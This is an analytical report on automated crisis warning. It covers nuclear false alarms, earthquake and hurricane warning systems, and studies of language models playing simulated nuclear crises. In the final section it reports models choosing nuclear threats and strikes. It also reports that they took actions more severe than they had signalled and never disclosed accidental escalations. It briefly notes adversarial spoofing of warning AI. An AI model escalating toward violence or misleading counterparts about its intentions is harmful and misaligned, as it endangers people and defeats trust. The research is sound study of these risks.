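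Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that they watched the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down, to reduce the chance of mistaking natural phenomena for a launch. Sunlight and clouds still caused a false alarm this time. The more reliable ground radars detected nothing, but they could not have picked up real missiles until several minutes later.

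Petrov's case is the strongest of the four for human judgement, because he decided before he could check the warning against a second sensor. An engineer could have written Petrov's reasoning into a rule, such as requiring radar confirmation of any warning of fewer than 20 missiles. But an attacker could exploit such a rule by opening with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders.

It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so other people would have examined it whatever he reported. The Soviet Union built the means to launch on warning, as *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out, but its forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. If Petrov had reported the alert as a real attack, his superiors would probably have looked for radar confirmation before doing anything irreversible.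 His report would still have been dangerous, because the year was tense and Soviet leaders already feared an American attack.

### A real rocket and a false message

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket from Norway that was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, writes that the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless, and that Russia has never officially disclosed the details. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) reports that President Boris Yeltsin said the launch led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system.

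Commanders kept Yeltsin informed until the rocket had passed its highest point of 1,400 kilometres, according to Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015). A rocket needs more than ten minutes to climb that high, so the alarm must have lasted at least that long. Because the rocket was real, another sensor might only have confirmed the warning. The flight path showed there was no attack, as it had with the Soviet exercise in March 1980. Relations between Russia and the West were also good at the time, which made it easier to wait.

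Human error, not a faulty sensor, caused the false alarm in Hawaii in 2018. On 13 January, a worker at the state's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying that this was not a drill. The military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had no cancellation message ready and did not send one until 38 minutes after the alert. The warning went to the public and not to nuclear forces, so it could not have led directly to a launch.

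### Could a rule have done as well?

A simple rule would be to treat a warning as unconfirmed until a second, different kind of sensor supports it.

| Alarm | Source of the warning | What exposed the mistake | Would the rule have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | NORAD's computer | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Yes |
| 1980 | NORAD's messages | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Yes |
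| 1983 | Satellites | Petrov's reasoning, then silent radars | Yes, after a wait |
| 1995 | Radar tracking a real rocket | The rocket's path | Not reliably |
| 2018 | A worker's mistake | The military had detected nothing | Yes |

The rule makes false alarms much rarer if the sensors' errors are independent. Two sensors that each give a false warning on one occasion in 100 would then both be wrong on 1/100 × 1/100 of occasions, or one in 10,000.

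A shared cause of error removes most of that gain. Suppose each sensor is still wrong once in 100, but a tenth of those errors come from something that fools both at once, such as a fault in a computer they share. That alone makes them jointly wrong once in 1,000. They will also sometimes fail at the same moment for separate reasons, which raises the total to about one in 925, nearly 11 times the rate if all their errors were independent. A third sensor connected to the same computer would barely help. Engineers call a fault like this a common-mode failure. In 1979 the matching screens at different command posts had a common cause that did not affect the direct lines to the satellites and radars.

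Independent sensors can also seem to confirm a false alarm by chance. If NORAD's chip had failed during the Soviet exercise in March 1980, officers checking the satellites would have seen real launches. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have escalated much further if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. A crisis makes such coincidences more likely, because both sides move their forces and test their equipment.

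Requiring two sensors to agree also makes missing a real attack more likely, as requiring more votes did in Aambø's alliance. A government that waits for both sensors has less time to act, which matters most if it believes it must launch before the enemy's warheads arrive.

People still noticed signs that no existing rule had caught and that nobody had told them to look for. In 1980 they noticed that the numbers were changing at random, and in 1983 Petrov noticed that five missiles made no sense as an attack. Once NORAD understood the faulty chip, it could write a rule to catch the same fault again. Human judgement was most useful the first time something went wrong, and it worked because the officers had other data to check.

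The record is too small to show how reliable this combination is. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, note that there is little public data on how often warnings led to conference calls, even in the United States. In all the known cases, somebody caught the false alarm, since a failure could have meant nuclear war. Even a system with a one-in-five chance of launching on each serious false alarm would get through four in a row safely 41% of the time.

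### Should AI help to read the warning?

People debating AI in missile warning mostly agree that a person should decide whether to launch, but they disagree about whether AI should help interpret the data beforehand. At a debate in January 2025, covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that it should. She said software could recognise a missile and work out its path faster than officers can, leaving the president more of the available half-hour to think.

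In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could also improve accuracy by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data, rejecting false tracks, and spotting readings that suggest a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude.

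Finding faulty equipment is the most promising of these uses, given what went wrong in 1979 and 1980. The time savings are less convincing. Officers noticed the inconsistencies in 1979 within a minute, so faster analysis would have gained them very little. Most of the delay in confirming an attack comes from waiting for the missiles to reach radar range, which software can't shorten. Leaders could act earlier on an AI's reading of the satellite data alone, but they would give up the radar check.

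Mineiro's opponent, Paul Scharre, once led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons. He asked what data anyone would use to train an AI for nuclear war. He also feared that officers would come to trust a system after years of accurate results in peacetime, and that it would then fail in a crisis. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks AI could give leaders more time but shares Scharre's concern about data, because signals in a crisis may look quite different from those in peacetime.

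The shortage of data is more serious for some tasks than for others. Engineers have plenty of data on launches, and even the 1980 system compared each heat signature with earlier Soviet ones. But they have almost no data on what a nuclear attack looks like during a crisis. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context. Scharre also claims that AI cannot adapt to new situations. This is too sweeping for the general models of late 2026, but their progress on other problems is not evidence that they can judge a nuclear warning.

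*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that because an AI with high average accuracy can still raise a rare false alarm, people would need extra time to check it, which could cancel out the time it saved. In 1979 and 1980, American officers evaluated about 98 possible threats a year, none of them an attack. At that rate, an AI that misjudged one in 1,000 would report a false attack about once a decade.

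The three also cite research in which small, deliberate changes to an input cause an AI to make errors that a person would easily avoid. An enemy might use such spoofing to hide a launch, or a third party might use it to fake one. If the AI cannot explain its assessment, officers may spend precious minutes trying to work out the reasons.

Their argument about time is persuasive if the system displays only "attack, 97% confidence", but much weaker if it displays "the satellites show 200 missiles and the radars show none", because an officer can check that in seconds. The design of the display matters as much as the accuracy of the model. Combining the data also creates a new danger of common-mode failure, since an error in one AI's summary would reach every command post that relies on it, as the test data did in 1979. Commanders could use the summary and keep the direct lines that exposed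 the earlier mistakes.

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continues.

Leaders could also gain time without AI. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the June 1980 alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski to make the government and its communications able to survive a very large attack. The president could then choose when to respond, instead of having only the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Making them survivable would be expensive, and no leader would want to test the result. But it would give a president hours to check whether a warning was real, whereas faster software might save a minute or two.

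## How well does automation work in earthquakes and storms?

Automation works very well for stopping trains in an earthquake and for predicting a hurricane's path, but less well for predicting a hurricane's strength. There is little good evidence on whether AI can plan an evacuation or a rescue. Most people get less than two minutes' warning before an earthquake. Earthquake agencies let computers issue the whole warning, while hurricane forecasters study the output of many models and write the forecast themselves.

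### Outrunning the shaking

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage. S-waves, which cause most of the dangerous shaking, travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Sensors near the source detect the P-waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's size and position, and the alert travels by radio or cable, far faster than either wave.

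Suppose the nearest sensors are 12 kilometres from the source, so the P-waves reach them after two seconds. If the computer takes four seconds to make its estimate and the phone network takes two more to deliver the alert, people receive it eight seconds after the earthquake begins. At a distance of d kilometres, the S-waves arrive after d/3.5 seconds, so people there get d/3.5 − 8 seconds of warning.

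| Distance from the source | S-waves arrive after | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km | 8 s | none |
| 50 km | 14 s | 6 s |
| 100 km | 29 s | 21 s |
| 200 km | 57 s | 49 s |

A town 100 kilometres from the source with only its own sensor would detect the P-waves 12 seconds before the S-waves arrived. The network gives the town 21 seconds because the network's sensors are closer to the source. But no network can give timely warning to the places nearest the source, which usually shake hardest.

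The automatic braking system on Japan's bullet trains had its hardest test on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast. A seismometer on the coast triggered a power cut on the high-speed line without human approval, and the loss of power applied the trains' emergency brakes. The brakes came on about ten seconds before the first shaking reached the trains and a little over a minute before the strongest. No train carrying passengers derailed, although an empty test train did near Sendai.

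The extra minute mattered much more than the first ten seconds. If a train travelling at 270 kilometres an hour brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, after ten seconds it is still travelling at about 240 kilometres an hour and has lost only a fifth of its kinetic energy. After 70 seconds it has slowed to about 70 kilometres an hour and lost 94% of that energy. Trains close to an earthquake have less time to slow down. In March 2022, another earthquake off the same coast derailed most of a bullet train's cars, though nobody on board died.

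The 2011 earthquake also exposed a weakness in the public warnings. A very large earthquake can take minutes to finish breaking the rock, so its first few seconds may look like those of a smaller one. Japan's weather agency alerted the north-east quickly, but its early magnitude estimates were much too low, and it did not warn the Tokyo area, where the shaking was also strong.

### An earthquake that never happened

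At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California received a false warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, and reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, according to Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*.

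The computer had wrongly classified readings from five seismometers as an earthquake. In its preliminary analysis, USGS (2026) found that three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth was broken, and the fifth, in an urban area, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not enough.

Fang reports that USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later, but FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says the correction took about an hour. The agency is now changing how the software recognises false readings, while trying to keep alerts as fast as before.

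Speed matters less far from the source, though. S-waves from Carson City would take about 90 seconds to reach a phone 200 miles away, and the shaking would be weak by then. If the system had waited another 20 seconds before alerting the Bay Area, P-waves from a real earthquake would have travelled another 120 kilometres and reached many more sensors. The absence of a signal at those sensors would have shown that the alert was false, and people in the Bay Area would still have had about a minute's warning of a real earthquake. The same delay would make a warning useless near the source.

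Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was its first "through and through" false alert. In earlier mistakes, the earthquakes were real, but alerts went to more people than necessary. Japan had a false alert of another kind in January 2018, when the weather agency's computer combined two small, distant earthquakes into one large one and warned the Tokyo region.

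### Scoring the hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Afterwards it measures two kinds of error. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, and intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual peak wind speeds.

Traditional weather models start with current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI models learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, and they run much faster. In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced an AI model built for hurricanes. Its training data included worldwide weather records and 45 years of tropical storms, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The model produces a set of 50 forecasts, known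 as an ensemble, and the National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores their average.

The official results for the 2025 Atlantic season come from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. They compare the forecasters and the models on the same set of forecasts, leaving out the first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available. These are the average track errors in nautical miles:

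| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC forecasters | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| European physics-based model | 38 | 65 | 103 | 126 | 175 |
| American physics-based model | 46 | 79 | 129 | 221 | 362 |

DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the forecasters' at three days. The forecasters' error was slightly smaller than DeepMind's only at five days, when the American model's error was more than twice as large as either.

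Intensity was much closer. The average errors, in knots, were:

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC forecasters | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| American regional hurricane model | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| American global physics-based model | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
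| European physics-based model | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Simple statistical baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

The baseline uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, so its error indicates how hard a season was to predict. The NHC defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. In 2025, the average intensity error across all the NHC's three-day Atlantic forecasts was 45% larger than in the previous five years. But the storms were also harder to predict, with the baseline's error 65% larger, so the forecasters' skill rose from 43% to 50%.

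These results only partly compare people with AI, because the forecasters could see DeepMind's output before they wrote their own forecasts. The top row of each table therefore scores people working with the model. The model alone forecast storm tracks better for most of the period that matters for an evacuation, and the forecasters would have had smaller track errors one to four days ahead if they had copied it. They could not have known this in June, when the model was new.

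The National Hurricane Center's (NHC) official Atlantic track forecasts did not outperform every individual model in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said the official forecast did outperform every model, which was true of the NHC's three-year averages, but those do not include DeepMind's model.

The forecasters' best results came with rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

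hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that the official forecasts of rapid intensification scored higher than every model available in real time, including DeepMind's. The score leaves out the easy cases in which nobody predicted rapid intensification and none occurred. Rapid intensification can turn a moderate storm into a disaster overnight, so human improvements on the models are useful here.

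One season is also a small sample. The three-day comparison covers 103 forecasts, but they come from no more than 11 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The track result is less likely to be luck because DeepMind also had smaller track errors than the forecasters in the eastern Pacific, by 22% at five days. Its intensity errors there were 23% larger than theirs at three days.

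### A second season

Only preliminary figures exist for 2026, because the NHC usually publishes its verification the following spring. The meteorologist Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports calculations by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, and its intensity errors were about the same. An NHC method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did best on intensity.

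Franklin's figures pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and probably come mostly from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms all season and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The official Atlantic comparison for 2026 will therefore provide very little evidence about strong storms.

Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes the forecasting company HurriLab's analysis of the storm's forecasts. The American and European physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's AI ensemble predicted the timing to within a few hours. A day's error in timing can leave people on the road when the storm arrives.

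AI models also differ greatly from each other. The European forecasting centre's AI ensemble predicted tracks well, but it predicted intensity less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction to its single-run AI model, which cut the intensity error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms. It had not yet applied the correction to the ensemble, which forecasters mostly use.

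### Forecasting Melissa

Six days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, it was a weak, slow-moving storm, and the models disagreed about which way it would turn. On 22 October, the National Hurricane Center noted that the average track from DeepMind's AI model had turned north-east, and that many of the model's runs hit Hispaniola, the island east of Jamaica.

The next day, DeepMind's track jumped abruptly to the other side of the range of predictions, according to the National Hurricane Center (NHC)'s *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025). The forecaster, Philippe Papin, moved the official track only slightly south, blending DeepMind's with the NHC's own combination of models. He followed the AI much more closely on intensity. Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, but all 50 of DeepMind's runs produced a major hurricane, and Papin forecast a peak of 125 knots.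 He was not relying on AI alone, since some regional physics-based models predicted an even stronger storm.

By the morning of 25 October, about 40 of the 50 runs reached Category 5, the highest class of hurricane. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin of the National Hurricane Center (NHC) wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain. He forecast 135 knots. Category 5 begins at 137 knots and the NHC forecasts in steps of five, so this was the highest forecast he could make below Category 5. His caution did very little harm, because he told Jamaicans in the same bulletin to finish all preparations that day. When 48 of the 50 runs reached Category 5, the NHC was forecasting a peak of 140 knots.

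Four days before landfall, the official track forecast for Hurricane Melissa was off by only 11 nautical miles, and Jamaica had almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the NHC specialist Reinhart reports that DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's track as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better, but that the forecasters beat every model on intensity up to four days ahead.

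Papin's small adjustments on 23 October reflect a deliberate policy. Forecasters prefer to wait to see whether a sudden change in a model's forecast is a real trend, and Lowry says the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts had much smaller errors than the official forecast but shifted far more between runs.

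A steady forecast helps officials who have to order evacuations, but average error does not measure steadiness. If a forecast swings from one island to another and back, officials may move thousands of people unnecessarily. But if a forecaster waits 12 hours to confirm a change that turns out to be real, people get 12 hours less warning. The NHC could keep the official track steady and publish the AI's range of tracks beside it to show officials when a large change might be coming.

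### Planning is harder to score

Hurricane Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, by Reinhart's preliminary count, even though the forecast was accurate. Someone still has to decide which roads to close, where to send ambulances and who gets the first buses. AI could help with these decisions, but the evidence for that is far weaker than for forecasting. Researchers can check a forecast against the storm's actual path, but they can't observe how many people would have died under a different evacuation plan.

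Researchers therefore turn to simulations. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that dividing work between AI agents and human experts cut civilian casualties in a simulated city emergency by 72% compared with ordinary human-in-the-loop methods. This figure needs caution, both because the emergency was simulated and because the universities and e-mail addresses listed in the paper look unreliable. It should be disregarded unless other researchers can reproduce it.

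Even with better simulations, it would still be unclear how widely the results apply. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) review 53 papers and question whether findings about one kind of team apply to another. In some disaster simulations the team physically rescues victims, while in others it only decides where to send rescuers.

A convincing trial of dispatch software would randomly assign shifts in a real control room to use the software or not, then compare how long the most urgent patients waited. Ambulance services handle enough calls to make this practical. Large evacuations are too rare for such a trial, so planners would have to test evacuation software on past storms. They could check its traffic predictions, but not how many lives it would have saved.

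### What nature makes easier

Delegating warnings is easier in natural disasters partly because there are many chances to learn. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than usual, and compared every one it could with what the storm did. Missile-warning officers have no real nuclear attacks to compare with their judgements.

Past storms are also a better guide to the next storm than past attacks are to the next attack, because an enemy can study the defences and disguise an attack, for example by following an airliner's route or sending a false IFF code. A hurricane does not change course in response to precautions such as Jamaica's airport closures. Faulty equipment can still signal a disaster that isn't happening, as it did in Nevada, but such faults are not designed to exploit weaknesses in the software.

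A stopped train can start again, which helps keep the C/L threshold for automatic braking low. An evacuation can do much more lasting harm. Dozens of people died during the evacuation of the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, many of them from heat or in a bus fire. Even if a computer can safely stop trains on its own, that does not justify giving it the authority to evacuate a city.

### Who gets the first bus?

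Suppose a town has ten buses and time for one trip before a storm. The buses can carry either 400 residents of a low-lying district or 100 nursing-home patients, whose wheelchairs and beds take up more room. Each resident has a 2% chance of dying if they stay, and each patient has a 6% chance. Moving the residents saves eight lives on average, and moving the patients saves six. A planner who wants to save the most lives would move the residents, but one who thinks the people in greatest danger should come first would move the patients.

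Software can estimate the 2% and the 6%, probably better than a tired official can, but more data will not settle which rule to follow. If nobody else chooses a rule, the programmer does so by default, perhaps by setting the software to move as many people as possible.

Alarm thresholds involve the same kind of choice. For example, a chemical plant might be able to shut down automatically when an earthquake alert arrives. If a shutdown would cost the owner $1 million and avert $20 million of damage to the plant, the owner would want one whenever the chance of damaging shaking is above 5%. If it would also prevent a leak that would do $80 million of damage to the neighbours, counting their losses lowers the threshold to 1%. At a 3% chance, the owner would keep the plant running, but the neighbours would want it shut. A more accurate sensor would make such disputes less frequent, but people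 would still have to decide whose losses count.

Elected officials or agencies answerable to them should therefore set and publish these rules before the emergency. People can then object to the order of evacuation while it can still be changed, and they know whom to question afterwards. After the false alert in Nevada, California lawmakers demanded an explanation from USGS (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). No person had approved that alert, but lawmakers could hold the agency to account because it had built the system and chosen its safeguards.

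## What do language models choose in simulated crises?

Language models often choose nuclear threats in simulated crises. How often they use nuclear weapons ranges from almost never to almost every time, depending on the model and the simulation's rules. Researchers can't check a model's choices against real nuclear wars, so they describe an invented crisis and record what the model does. The results matter even if no government gives a language model the authority to launch, because a model that only drafts options for a headquarters still affects which ones leaders consider.

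### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as the leaders of imaginary countries. In each simulation, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design. All five models escalated, moving to more severe levels of threat or force in ways that were hard to predict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual final training, in which a model learns from people's ratings to produce the kind of answers they prefer.

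Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The experts advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and three OpenAI models separately simulated teams playing the same game. Teams could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten, and the newer GPT-4o on nine.

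The models were more warlike than the experts in some choices but not in others. All three more often recommended holding fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often favoured letting an AI weapon do the targeting. The models were also poor at imitating particular people. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated advisers rarely argued with each other. A government that used such a model to simulate a rival's cabinet would learn little about the disagreements inside it.

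### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes much longer contests between newer models. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a bigger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

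On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

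Comparing each model's signals with its actions showed how far an opponent could trust it. Claude's milder actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but when it took actions scoring above 500, it went further than it had signalled 60% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall.

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model that had the accident learned that the move was unintended. There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent about one, although Payne's prompts had suggested doing so. In a real crisis, admitting an accident may be the quickest way to stop the other side from retaliating.

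The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels. It includes moves that accidents made more severe.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 450 or more | 850 or more | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

### What happened in 95% of the games?

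In 20 of the 21 simulated games, or 95%, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert, moving weapons forward or setting off a test explosion. King's College London's own headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the figure for signalling. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* instead reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes", a much more serious act, in 95% of the scenarios.

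The confusion started in Payne's paper, which also gives 95% as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. This second figure covers every game in which some move scored 450 or more. A single strike on a military target scores 450, but a threat to destroy cities scores 850 and a final warning 950, so a threat alone could make a game count as nuclear use. An accident could also turn a threat scoring 350 into a strike. Models may therefore have deliberately used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games, although the table suggests the number was still high.

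*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that moves at 450 or above made up at most 11% of any model's actions. A 20-turn game with one nuclear strike counts as a nuclear game even if the other 19 turns were peaceful, though one strike would be enough to matter in a real war.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a crisis in which each side believed the other was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. In one game it had chosen several strikes on military targets, three steps below all-out war, and in the other the final warning, one step below.

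The LessWrong critique objects that Payne still counts both wars in GPT-5.2's totals and in one passage calls the model "willing" to go to all-out war. The objection is correct that GPT-5.2 chose only the final warning. But all-out war was the next step up, and any accident would have started it, so the choice carried a 5% to 15% risk of all-out war. A human leader who knowingly took that risk would share the blame for the result.

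*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes all three models as treating battlefield nuclear weapons as one more step in a conflict, with little sign of the taboo that has held among human leaders since 1945. This broader finding does not depend on the 95% figure. Claude threatened cities in most of its games but never attacked them. The models treated all-out war differently from a limited strike, but their limit on escalation was much higher than most people's would be.

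### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

GPT-5.2 was the most cautious model in the scenarios without a deadline. It reached 450 in only 17% of those games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 in every game and won six of eight. Its median peak rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, halfway between threatening cities and a final warning.

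In one of these games, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory on turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it chose a limited strike and won. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

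Payne concludes that GPT-5.2's caution depends on the situation, so a test without time pressure may make a model look safer than it is. This matters for crisis automation, where a shortage of time is usually the reason for using a machine. But the games do not isolate the effect of the deadline. The four scenarios with deadlines were different crises from the three without, and some of the four had far more alarming briefings. One told each leader that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne does report that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of that crisis, without an enforced deadline, which supports his explanation. Playing every crisis many times with a deadline and many times without one would isolate the deadline's effect.

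### Why did no model give ground?

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose one in any game. Their mildest choice was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did about 7% of the time. Payne suggests that training may have left models unable to capitulate, or that they treat every concession as fatal to their reputation.

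The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A lead of five points won the game. A large concession was therefore close to giving up, while an all-out nuclear attack could win outright if the other side did not launch one too. Nuclear war wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The game thus left out most of H, the harm that acting causes, from the threshold H/(H + A), so it is not surprising that the models acted.

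The rules do not fully explain GPT-5.2's choices, though. In the open-ended games it often chose mild actions while it was losing, so it was not simply trying to maximise its points. It never proposed a ceasefire, although doing so would have been only slightly worse for it than the actions it chose.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a long game. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding or removing sentences. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, each time in a new conversation with the options in a new order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

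In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear option in between 8% of answers (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) and 23% (GLM, another Chinese model), and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

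The answers varied much more between runs than these averages suggest. Models gave the same answer on all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of the differences were minor, such as threatening conventional force on one run and using it on the next. But on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and not on others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
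|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Inconsistency is a separate problem from aggressiveness. If a model always recommends a nuclear threat in the same fifth of situations, testers can identify those situations and officers can allow for them. But if it recommends a threat on a random 20% of runs of the same question, a tester who asks five times will see no threat about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An officer who wants a tougher recommendation has an 89% chance of getting one within ten tries. Two headquarters giving the same model the same reports will get conflicting advice on whether to make a threat 32% of the time.

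It also makes mistakes harder to trace. NORAD found its faulty chip in June 1980 by making the fault happen again, but an investigator may never get a language model to repeat an answer unless someone saved its exact settings.

A split in a model's answers may still be useful. If experts would divide 60 to 40 on a question, a model whose answers divide the same way is reflecting real uncertainty, and the danger is that an officer will be shown only one answer. Software could ask the model the question 20 times and report the split. Jensen's team has no expert answers to compare with, so nobody knows how much of the models' disagreement reflects real uncertainty.

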